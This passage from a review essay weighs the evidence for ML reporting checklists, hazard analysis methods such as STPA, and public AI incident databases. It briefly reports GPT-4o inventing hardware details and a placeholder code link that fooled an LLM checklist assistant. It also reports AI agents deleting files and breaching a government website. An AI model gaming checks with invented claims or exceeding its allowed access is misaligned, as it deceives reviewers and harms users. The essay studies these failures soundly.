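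Conferences on natural language processing (NLP) introduced a similar checklist in 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 responses from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. They compared accepted papers with 50 papers from 2018 that other researchers had checked by hand. Reporting rose on eight of the ten items they could compare, including training settings and summary statistics. It then levelled off over the following year, when the rate for each item differed by at most 6.6 percentage points between conferences, apart from a few items whose wording or answer options had changed.

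The rise is less certain because the later figures are self-reported. For 45.9% of submissions, authors said they had linked to their code. If they overstated this as much as NeurIPS authors apparently did, the true figure would be about 33%. Similar overstatement on other items could account for some of the improvement since 2018.

Conferences generally accepted submissions with more "yes" answers at higher rates, but they accepted those with "yes" to every item less often than this trend predicted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some submitters ticked everything just to get through the form.

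The checklist reminded authors what to include but did not set a minimum standard, so a paper could still be accepted if its authors answered "no" to an item. Nearly one in 11 submissions with new data neither shared the data nor described how the authors had collected them. Conferences accepted 28.9% of these, compared with 39.4% of all submissions.

### A randomised trial in animal research

The closest randomised evidence comes from outside machine learning. In the IICARus trial (2019), Hair, Macleod, Sena and colleagues studied 1,689 manuscripts on animal experiments submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE*. The journal asked a randomly chosen half of the authors to complete a checklist based on ARRIVE, a set of guidelines for reporting such experiments. Trained assessors then compared the accepted papers with the guidelines.

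No paper in either group met every requirement. The only item that clearly improved was the share of papers describing how the animals were housed and cared for, which rose from 52% to 74%.

Unlike the conference studies, this trial had assessors read the papers instead of relying on the authors' answers, and it included a comparison group that would have revealed any general improvement in reporting. Its result is therefore a reason to doubt that the conference checklists achieved as much as the simple comparisons suggest.

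The machine-learning checklists may still have had some effect. Researchers who did not randomise their animals cannot correct that when a journal sends them a form, but machine-learning authors can often add a link to their code or rerun an experiment. Pineau and colleagues also cite a study in which CONSORT, a checklist for clinical trials, made reports more complete.

### A language model as checklist assistant

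If authors fill in checklists carelessly, software might check their answers. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) offered an assistant built on GPT-4 to people submitting papers to NeurIPS 2024. The conference's checklist had 15 questions, each with an answer and a short justification. The assistant compared these with the text of the paper, suggested improvements and marked each item as fine or needing improvement. Only the people submitting saw the results.

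The assistant handled 234 submissions of 184 papers. Among the 63 authors who answered surveys before and after using it, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change their paper or checklist. The share who had expected it to be useful was about 20 percentage points higher than the share who found it so. In 52 written comments on problems, 20 authors complained of inaccuracy and 14 of excessive strictness. Every submission received requests for improvement on at least eight of the 15 checklist items, and over half received them on 12 or more. Authors would have found it hard to tell which of so many requests mattered.

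Authors resubmitted 40 of the papers, and in 39 of them they had rewritten at least one justification. More than half of the rewritten justifications had at least doubled in length. This shows authors responded to the assistant, but longer justifications do not necessarily make a paper better.

Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether authors could cheat. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications in response to the assistant's feedback, in up to three attempts and without changing the paper. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. GPT-4o sometimes invented a description of the computers used or gave a placeholder web address for the code, and the assistant accepted both.

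A better model might detect the invented hardware, but authors would have better models too. A safer approach is to verify claims directly, for example by opening the link and running the code. Goldberg and colleagues did not show reviewers the results, so authors in the trial had little reason to cheat. Authors would have more reason to cheat if a conference used the assistant to reject papers.

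Accuracy figures for such assistants also need a baseline. Liu and Shah tested GPT-4 on 119 checklist items from 15 NeurIPS papers. The authors had answered "yes" to every item, and GPT-4 judged 86.6% of the items correctly. But "yes" was the right answer for 86.6% of them, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored just as well.

GPT-4 was still more useful than that program. It disagreed with three-quarters of the authors' roughly 16 wrong answers, or about 12. It made about 16 mistakes in total, including the four wrong answers it missed, so it must also have disputed about 12 correct answers. Roughly half of its warnings were therefore justified. That could be good enough for an author who can quickly dismiss a false alarm, but not for a conference that rejects papers automatically.

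### Errors that remain in published experiments

More complete reporting makes mistakes easier to find. In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) looked for simple mistakes in 49 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain defects, partly by reconstructing the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions from the published results.

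Suppose a paper describes a test of a model on 1,000 program files, 100 of them defective. It reports that the model found 80% of the defective files and that half of the model's warnings were correct. The model must have given 80 correct warnings and 80 false ones, missed 20 defective files and correctly passed the other 820. Its accuracy is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. If the paper gives the accuracy as 95%, at least one of its numbers is wrong.

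Shepperd and colleagues found demonstrable errors in 22 of the 49 papers. Sixteen had inconsistent results like the one above, seven failed to adjust for running many significance tests, and one of these papers had both problems. Running many tests without adjustment makes a false positive likely, much as retesting an inadequate model makes it likely to pass by chance. The true error rate may be higher, because 29% of the results had too little information to check. However, some of the errors may be harmless typos, and the sample covers only one narrow field.

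In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 101 papers from 2019 to 2023. They found 427 issues, and only one paper had none. The number of issues per paper did not fall over the five years.

These figures do not show that errors have become more common since the earlier audit, because Destefanis and colleagues counted 50 papers behind paywalls and 82 without a link to code as issues, and did not repeat the consistency check that had exposed most of the earlier errors. But some of the issues threaten the results. In 31 papers, the model had not been tested on held-out data, or it was unclear whether it had. Another 18 papers used many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests.

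Only 19 of the 101 papers linked to their code, compared with about three-quarters of accepted papers at NeurIPS 2019. The improvement in code sharing at NeurIPS had not spread to this field. Two papers also contained phrases such as "novel insects" in place of "new bugs", a sign that someone had used software to disguise copied text. Reviewers had evidently not read these two papers closely, and checklists help little when that happens.

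Both audits found the kinds of mistake that a good checklist might prevent, though neither tested one. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) proposes a 32-item checklist for scientists in any field who use machine learning to support a scientific claim. Its eight groups of items cover a study from its goals to the limits of its conclusions. One group deals with data leakage, which occurs when information from the test data gets into training and makes a model look better than it is.

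Under REFORMS, authors are also asked to state which population their claim is about and to justify treating their data as representative of it. This could have exposed the weakness of model B, the earlier example of an X-ray model that fails on portable images. A team that claimed its model works on chest X-rays in general, and knew that the type of scanner matters, would have had to explain why nearly all its images came from fixed scanners.

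Nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on the items after reviewing past errors. Their agreement is a reason to think the items are sensible, but it is not evidence that scientists who use the list make fewer mistakes.

### Better instructions or a ready-made environment

Most studies check only what a paper reports, and few test whether other people can use the work. In *From Guidelines to Practice*, Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel (2026) watched people try to run published methods for analysing social data, such as sorting posts by topic. One group used public code with its original instructions. A second group used code with instructions that the research team had improved using a checklist. A third group had the improved instructions and an online environment with the necessary software already installed.

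| | Original instructions | Improved instructions | Improved instructions and ready-made environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 18 | 19 | 10 |
| Successful | 72.2% | 84.2% | 90.0% |
| Errors per session | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Needed major changes to the code | 55.6% | 36.8% | 0% |

The differences in success were not statistically significant. Errors caused by the published materials, such as missing files or outdated software, fell significantly with the ready-made environment but not with improved instructions alone. The original and improved versions were different pieces of code, so this was not a randomised controlled trial with matched tasks, and some methods may have been easier to run than others.

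The result still makes sense, because a checklist can remind authors to name the version of each software package, but users then have to install those versions correctly. The environment removes that step. In the CheckList study, by contrast, the list seemed to matter more than the software, probably because unaided testers mainly struggled to think of what to test.

The one failure in the environment came from a lack of memory. Code can also run without an error and still give a wrong answer, and only 20% of the environment's users said they could check their output against a reference result, compared with 63% of those who had the improved instructions alone.

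### The missing trial

A reporting checklist can improve a working system only if authors add the missing information, a reader uses it to find a mistake, a developer changes the system as a result, and the change prevents failures in use. The conference studies cover only the first of these steps, and their evidence on it is mixed. The CheckList experiment went further, since its participants found faults in a model, but nobody tracked whether those faults were repaired.

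Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies can often see whether their models' predictions come true, and that this is a better test of an application than a checklist. Companies could use the same feedback to test the checklist. In the missing trial, researchers would randomly assign some teams to use an engineering list such as the ML Test Score, then count failures of all the teams' systems in service. A company with many teams could introduce the list in stages and in random order, as the Norwegian hospitals did with the surgical checklist. Teams still waiting for the list should get the same extra time for testing, so that the trial measures the effect of the list rather than the extra time. The trial should also continue through several retrainings.

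Such a trial need not be impossibly large. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 25% fall in the failure rate at the usual 5% significance level, with equal exposure with and without the list. If failures are independent, the number they need to observe without the list is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/0.75) / (ln 0.75)² ≈ 221,

together with about 166 with the list. In practice, a single fault can cause hundreds of failures, and some teams' systems fail far more often than others, so the trial would need more data and a good number of teams. Deaths and serious injuries would usually be too rare to count, so the trial would have to include near misses.

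The researchers could not rely on staff to report problems, because the checklist might also change how readily people report them. Someone who does not know which teams have the checklist would have to review a random sample of each system's outputs.

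## Interviews with machine-learning teams and trials of hazard analysis

Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, done before any harm occurs. Safety engineers use it to find problems that are not yet on any checklist. Researchers have tried to bring two hazard analysis methods, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), to machine learning. They have interviewed practitioners about both, and a few teams have tried STPA on real systems.

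### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on the space shuttle and in American nuclear power plants. They list what each part of a system has to do and how it could go wrong. They then score each possible failure from 1 to 10 on how severe its effect would be, how likely it is and how hard it would be to detect. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, and deal with the failures that have the highest numbers first.

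Suppose a hospital has a model that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team might score two failures like this:

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warning screen goes blank | 9 | 3 | 1 | 27 |
| The model receives out-of-date heart readings | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |

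The out-of-date readings get priority because nobody would notice them. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the detection scale in reverse, with 10 for the failures easiest to detect. This is probably a mistake, since it would put the blank screen first.

Multiplying the scores can produce odd rankings. A fatal failure that is rare and easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, below a nuisance that scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Engineers using FMEA also work part by part, so they can miss accidents in which every part works as intended.

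### System-theoretic process analysis

STPA is based on Nancy Leveson's view of accidents as failures of control. The analysts work backwards from harm in four steps:

1. They list the losses they want to prevent, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, by which actions, and what feedback the controller gets.
3. They ask how each control action could be unsafe: if it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or continued for too long or too short a time.
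4. They work out why this might happen and write requirements to prevent it.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied the method to a real sepsis model at a Dutch hospital. Sepsis in premature babies is easy to confuse with other conditions, and laboratory tests tend to detect it late, so doctors often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, which can harm the baby. The model is meant to prompt earlier testing.

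The most serious loss is the death or injury of a baby, and the hazards include a late diagnosis and unnecessary antibiotics. The analysis covered three control actions: the model alerts the doctor, the doctor orders a blood test, and the doctor diagnoses and treats the baby. Each could be unsafe in four ways, which gave 12 unsafe control actions. The four for the alarm were:

| Unsafe alarm | Possible result | Possible cause |
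|---|---|---|
| None when the risk is high | The doctor assumes the baby is well | The model underestimates the risk |
| False alarm | Unnecessary tests or antibiotics | The model overestimates the risk |
| Late alarm | Treatment starts late | New readings reach the model slowly |
| Too many alarms | Staff ignore them or switch them off | The alarm threshold takes no account of context |

A test of the model alone would probably miss that it raises too many alarms. Developers might lower the threshold to catch more cases of sepsis, which would improve one test score but lead staff to ignore the alarm. A hospital that had done a hazard analysis could limit false alarms and monitor how often doctors respond.

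The analysis also identified a hazard in the training data, which might include measurements that doctors took only because they already suspected sepsis. A model could then learn to detect the doctors' suspicion. It would do well on past records but be useless as an early warning.

### Thirty practitioners' first impressions

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, such as discrimination. The interviewers invited people they knew of through professional networks and conferences, and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees were 11 researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers, mostly at large multinational companies in North America.

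None of the 30 participants was an expert in safety engineering. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with them for about ten. Participants strongly agreed that both methods would give useful structure to work that was often improvised. Several liked that STPA starts with the people who could be harmed. FMEA was closer to what some of them already did.

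They were much less confident that their companies would use either method. Product teams are rewarded for launching products, and risk assessment can delay a launch. One participant said they had a month to build a set of test cases for a product. Another said it was hard to get anyone to write down a model of the entire system, which is the second step of STPA. A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new type of person.

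Some objections were about the technology itself. FMEA requires a team to estimate how likely a failure is, but one researcher said that for some risks nobody could tell whether the probability was 10% or 90%. Participants also doubted that either method would work for a general-purpose model with no defined use.

The praise is weak evidence, since these people already worked on managing risk and had seen each method for only a few minutes. Their doubts deserve more weight, because they knew their employers well and had reason to want the methods to succeed. Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight practitioners and reached similar conclusions, citing weak incentives, the pace of the industry and a tendency to underestimate the work involved. But the larger study included only two engineers, though engineers would have to do much of the analysis.

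Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, worked with 48 practitioners to design a fairness checklist. They concluded that a checklist could formalise improvised processes and strengthen the position of employees already raising concerns, but that its success would depend on the organisation's culture. The study shows what practitioners want from a checklist but doesn't establish whether systems built with one are fairer.

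There is little sign that hazard analysis has since become routine. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, write that developers of machine-learning products seldom try to anticipate hazards. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that frontier developers' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic method. These companies may do more hazard analysis than they describe publicly.

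### STPA at Google

Google has tried STPA on a larger scale, though its published examples involve conventional software. According to Mylius, two engineers spent five months, part-time, on a pilot study of service reliability. They found defects and judged that the same analysis, done earlier, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If that judgement is right, the analysis took little effort for its benefit. But they made the judgement after the incidents, when the causes were easier to spot.

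Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, explain the method using a 2021 outage. A program at Google monitors how much computing capacity each service uses and reduces the allowance of any service that consistently uses less than its share. The usage figure it received for one critical service was far too low, so it scheduled a large cut. The program waited several weeks before making the cut so that somebody could intervene, but it did not notify anyone, and the cut caused a significant outage.

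The program had followed its rules correctly, so searching it for a broken part would not have helped. Engineers using STPA would have asked what could make a cut unsafe and where the program got its data on what each service was using. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that Google's engineers had paid much more attention to how the program calculated cuts than to the information it received. They also report that in other systems, analyses that each took only weeks of engineering time have uncovered hundreds of possible failure scenarios, which Google dealt with before they caused an outage.

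Nobody knows how many of those scenarios would have happened. Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not compare outage rates between services that had an analysis and services that did not. They say that failures at Google have become rarer over 25 years, but the company only began teaching STPA in 2021, so most of that improvement must have other causes.

Google's experience with training supports what the interviewees said about time. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, reports that a three-day STPA workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came, and most attendees never tried the method on their own systems. Google responded with tutorials of 30 and 60 minutes and began work on a self-paced course. Klein, Barroso and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA for Software Workshop*, offered reliability engineers a one-afternoon version. If staff at a company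 that promotes STPA struggle to find time for it, staff at smaller companies will probably struggle more.

### Case studies of AI systems

Rismani and colleagues developed PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a version of STPA for AI, using three systems: the sepsis model, an experimental program that learns how much insulin to give a patient with diabetes, and image generators that artists use to plan videos.

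PHASE keeps the four steps but makes three main changes. Analysts consider losses such as reduced privacy and creativity, as well as death and injury. They study how people collect data, build the model and use it, since developers have more control over those processes than over what a model learns. They also look for hazards that appear when retraining or wider use changes what the system does.

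The analysis of the insulin system found 17 unsafe control actions, all involving too much or too little insulin. For example, a faulty glucose sensor could lead the program to choose the wrong dose, and the patient, who has no active part in the decision, would have no chance to correct it. The image generators had no defined use, so the researchers chose one: making and sharing a storyboard. This makes the analysis manageable, but a company would have to repeat it for every important use of a general-purpose model.

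One researcher led all three analyses, then checked the hazards against published work and with experts. Students in a graduate course also tried an early version of the guideline. The case studies show that the steps can be applied to different kinds of AI and identify plausible hazards. No comparison group analyzed the same systems for the same amount of time without PHASE, so the studies can't establish whether it finds more hazards than an ordinary discussion would. The sepsis model was still running in the background without affecting patients, and the insulin program was still in research, so neither had a record of failures that the analysis could have reduced.

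The results also depend on who does the analysis. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts work on the same system and compare their lists. If the lists overlapped very little, each analyst would probably be missing a lot.

### Hazard analysis by experiment

The insulin program uses reinforcement learning, in which a single network may make every decision. When it does, engineers cannot examine functions such as navigation, steering and landing separately. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the task into phases and tests each phase under increasingly difficult conditions.

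They tried this on a simulated delivery drone. The unsafe control actions for avoiding obstacles included turning too late and not turning sharply enough. In a test with a single tree, the drone's success rate fell as the wind rose:

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Even with no wind, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres. These near misses counted as successes, so the success rate hid a weakness that the distance requirement from the first step of the analysis revealed.

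Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second if the obstacles were like those in training. This is too generous, because if each figure comes from 20 flights, as the recorded flight paths suggest, one failure in 20 is consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 22%. They also added training in stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but did not publish results for the retrained drone, so it is unclear whether the changes worked or whether they made the drone worse in calm air. Even without STPA, an experienced tester might have thought of trying stronger winds.

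### Language models as assistants

More companies might have time for hazard analysis if software did some of the work. Hong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. The model suggested people and organisations the chatbot could affect, what each might lose, and the hazards that could lead to those losses. The researchers ended up with 20 groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

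Some suggestions were useful, such as the hazard that the chatbot might recommend a trail during dangerous conditions. Others were closer to missing product features, such as a lack of personalisation. With human supervision, the model merged the list into 50 distinct hazards, and the researchers designed safeguards for three of them. PHASE's guideline, by contrast, recommends no more than ten losses and two to six hazards to begin with.

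The analysis was more useful when the researchers applied it to their own safeguards. They had proposed a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot, then realised that nobody was required to look at it and that staff might start ignoring its notifications. They added automatic alerts, a process for eliminating false ones, and a monthly check-in with the person responsible.

Newer language models could probably produce better lists, but people would still have to decide which hazards matter and persuade a product team to act. Hong and colleagues warn that developers may rely too heavily on the model, and that those without safety training may do a superficial analysis. A company could also file an easily generated list of 1,159 hazards as proof of diligence without changing anything.

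### Testing whether the method finds more

Mylius applied STPA to a published outline of a safety argument for an AI agent working inside an AI company, and found causes of failure that the outline did not cover, such as commercial pressure to delay a shutdown. The outline was not meant to be complete, so this was not a fair comparison of methods. Mylius recommends that AI companies run a better one, in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat, record the time it takes, and check the hazards they find against those the company already knew about.

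A trial of hazard analysis, like a checklist trial, should give a second team the same number of hours to look for hazards in its usual way. Someone who does not know which team found each hazard should then rate how serious it is, because finding more hazards is no improvement if they are trivial.

Past incidents could provide a harder test. A company could give analysts a system's design from just before an outage they had never heard of, and see whether they identify the cause. This would remove the benefit of hindsight that makes Google's pilot difficult to interpret. It would also show how many other hazards the analysts ranked above the one that caused the outage.

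## Public databases of AI incidents

Companies could use records of past failures to test a hazard analysis or to find hazards that nobody on the team has thought of. Four public databases collect such records for AI, mostly from news stories. The oldest began in late 2018 as a spreadsheet kept by Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher who wanted AI to have a shared record of accidents like aviation's. McGregor argued in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that companies repeat one another's mistakes because they have no collective memory of them.

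### From event to entry

| Collection | Where entries come from | What it adds or includes | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Articles, court filings and posts that people submit | Alleged harms and near harms, approved by human editors | Entry numbers up to 1828 (mid-November 2026) |
| AIAAIC repository | Public information and submissions | Incidents and wider controversies, such as job losses and misleading marketing | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues (September 2024) |
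| OECD monitor | News articles, collected automatically | Incidents and hazards, labelled by a language model | About 18,935 (November 2026) |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AI Incident Database | Categories and severity scores, assigned by a language model | 1,600 (2026) |

The AIAAIC figures come from *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), and the MIT figure from MIT's *How is AI harming us?*

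In the AI Incident Database, a report is one document and an incident is the event it describes. When somebody submits an article, an editor checks that it alleges an AI system caused harm or nearly did, then attaches it to an existing incident or opens a new one. The database held 6,173 reports by May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). Its coverage depends heavily on a small group of volunteers. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that 123 named contributors had sent 84% of 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit stories they happen to read, though some also search for them.

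The OECD tracks AI incidents and hazards without volunteers. A news platform groups articles about the same event, and a language model labels each article as describing an incident, a hazard or something unrelated. The event takes the most common label. For example, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an event first classed as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard.

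Automation produces many more entries, but some have little to do with failures. In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components as a hazard, though an engineer could learn nothing from it. It also listed an incident that an engineer could learn from, in which the AI model Claude accidentally deleted a law professor's lecture notes, although the professor got the files back.

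### One bus crash, several counts

On 9 November 2026, a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. It was the first day of a passenger trial. None of the eight people on board was hurt, and the city suspended the service. The AI Incident Database lists the crash as Incident 1825, but other definitions would treat it differently:

| Definition | Does the crash count? |
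|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment | Yes |
| AIAAIC: a public disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that causes or could cause harm | Yes |
| OECD: actual harm is an incident, plausible harm is a hazard | An incident if the crash damaged property, otherwise a hazard |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident": includes death, serious injury and serious property damage | Probably not |
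| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident": grave events involving frontier models | No |

The total also depends on how reports are grouped. If newspapers covered the crash immediately and its cause two weeks later, the editors of the AI Incident Database would attach both stories to Incident 1825. The OECD's software processes news in four-day windows, so it might create two entries. Someone counting each person at risk separately would record eight near misses.

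The same database page lists three events in which AI agents under test interacted with the website and staff of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Editors gave all three a single number because the events arose from the same series of tests. Sidhu and colleagues list as one of the field's open problems how to decide when one incident ends and another begins. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

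### Labels for cause, harm and severity

Researchers sort entries with taxonomies, which are fixed sets of categories, and some of these describe causes. The taxonomy in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) covers a system's goal, the technology it uses and the technical reasons it failed. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential". In the first 41 incidents they annotated, 51% of the labels were "potential", because news stories rarely contain enough technical evidence.

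MIT's causal taxonomy instead classifies harms by whether a person or an AI caused them, whether they were intentional, and whether they happened before or after deployment. These categories are easier to assign from a news story but less useful for repairs. For example, "AI, unintentional, after deployment" could describe both a bus hitting a wall and a chatbot inventing a court case.

Other taxonomies classify harm. One from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* builds on this taxonomy and scores severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each of ten types of harm.

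Even experts often disagree about these scores. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After researchers revised its instructions, the language model Opus 4.6 agreed with the reviewers' final joint labels at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. But the researchers had revised the instructions using the same ten incidents, so the model will probably do worse on new ones. MIT plans a larger test that includes incidents held back for checking.

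More reviewers would reduce uncertainty about an incident's cause and severity but not eliminate it. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) conclude from indexing more than 750 incidents that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable.

### Why a rising count may not mean rising danger

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a count of incidents mixes three things: how much people use a system, how often it causes harm per use, and how likely somebody is to report the harm. Roughly,

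entries = uses × failures per use × share of failures that reach the database

Suppose a database gains 20 entries about a product in one year and 40 in the next. The product may have become more dangerous, but it could also have become twice as reliable:

| | Uses | Failures per 10,000 uses | Failures | Share reported | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 4 | 400 | 5% | 20 |
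| Second year, if use quadruples | 4 million | 2 | 800 | 5% | 40 |
| Second year, if use and press interest double | 2 million | 2 | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Second year, if the product gets worse | 1 million | 8 | 800 | 5% | 40 |

Nobody could tell these second years apart from the entries alone.

Public databases probably include only a small share of AI failures. Before a failure is added, somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and tell someone else. The database then has to find the report and judge it to be within scope. If 80% of cases passed each of these six steps, the database would include 26% of failures. If half passed each step, it would include fewer than 2%. Cases that are dramatic, reported in English and obviously about AI are the most likely to be included. A credit-scoring model that quietly penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country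 with little English-language press may never appear.

Editors' choices also affect the totals. The AI Incident Database added 108 incident numbers from November 2025 to January 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 from May to July 2026, an increase of 37%. But at least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Daniel Atherton, an editor, had decided to search the local press there for older cases. In the later roundup, Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Some of the new entries describe events from several years earlier.

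Dates are a problem for the OECD's monitor too. One of its entries for 10 November 2026 covers Australia's decision to create an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a government website in June. The software labelled the entry an incident because the article mentions the breach, so a monthly chart would place a June event in November. The rules for inclusion can also change. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the AI Incident Database still constantly refines its criteria after eight years.

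### Estimating exposure for chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues ask analysts to separate how much a system is used from how dangerous it is. Analysts first specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. They then estimate exposure and harm separately for two periods. As an example, the researchers examined conversations in which people in the United States sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They counted a reply as harmful if it encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

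| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | almost 10 times |
| Separate individual cases among the OECD entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
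| Harmful replies per 100 conversations | 60 | 33 | down 44% |

The number of database entries rose much faster than the estimated harm, while the harm per conversation fell. Most of the OECD's 77 entries were duplicates, follow-up stories about lawsuits or general articles about the risk.

The entries also varied greatly in severity, so counting them gives a suicide the same weight as a researcher's safety test. The 12 in the AI Incident Database for 2025 included six individual cases, three safety tests and three broad accounts of a problem. A language model's estimate of the total number of harms in these entries ranged from 10,014 to 110,025, nearly all from two of the broad accounts.

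The estimates in the lower half of the table are rough. They apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and OpenAI measured harmful replies in conversations it described as challenging. The true rates are probably lower if ordinary conversations are easier to handle. The trend could still be right if the error was similar in both years. Mengesha and colleagues calculate a 59% chance that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell, a 10% chance that the risk per conversation grew without exposure falling, and a 32% chance that the data show no clear trend.

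The trend for deepfake scams and cyberattacks could not be classified, partly because attackers do not disclose how often they try and fail. More reliable incident rates are available for some cars and cloud services, whose operators record how much people use them.

### What analysts have learned from the entries

The entries are more useful for showing which failures recur. At least nine of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 involve invented or wrong citations and quotations in legal cases. Lawyers had used several products, including ChatGPT, Claude and a research tool from Westlaw. Looking up every citation would make a good checklist item, because law firms can require it without knowing why language models invent cases.

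Many other entries are of little use for studying reliability. Of the same 148 entries, Atherton put 27 under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence and 12 under sexual imagery. In most of these cases, the AI did what its user wanted. McGregor separates such misuse from accidents and from attacks on AI systems because each needs a different response.

MIT reports that the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud and manipulation rose. The number of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness could still have risen. If accidents go from 50 of 100 entries to 60 of 300, their share drops from 50% to 20%. Simon Mylius, who helped develop MIT's tracker, told TIME that mixing technologies as different as cars and chatbots makes trends very hard to see.

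Linking reports to incidents reduces double counting and can give a fuller account of an event. When a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse, one headline said 24 workers had gone to hospital and another said 54 had been treated. Editors filed both reports under one incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes software that suggests which incident a new report belongs to, trained and tested on 3,805 reports of 815 incidents. Giving the software the full description as well as the title improved its rankings by 15 to 25 percentage points. The software could save editors time, but it cannot add details that journalists did not report.

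### What the entries leave out

Those missing details are often the ones an engineer would need. Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, compared the fields in three databases and found that most covered matters such as location and industry, while few covered causes, effects or the response. They recommended recording changes to the data and each retraining, because a model may change several times before anyone notices a failure. An entry about model B, the X-ray model from earlier, might record that a hospital's AI missed a fracture but omit both the portable scanner and the model's version.

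Broad labels can hide important differences between incidents, even when journalists have reported those differences. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. In one, the vehicle braked unexpectedly, and in the other, it misidentified a stop sign. Both could be classified as collisions caused by distribution shift, though they would probably need different repairs.

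### A record for incidents involving AI agents

Investigating an agent is harder because it acts through other software. Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors include the task, the available tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent handled a particular task, such as overlooking a message or choosing a bad plan. The researchers use this term without assuming that the agent thinks like a person.

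They recommend putting some information in every incident report and keeping more sensitive material for investigators:

| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
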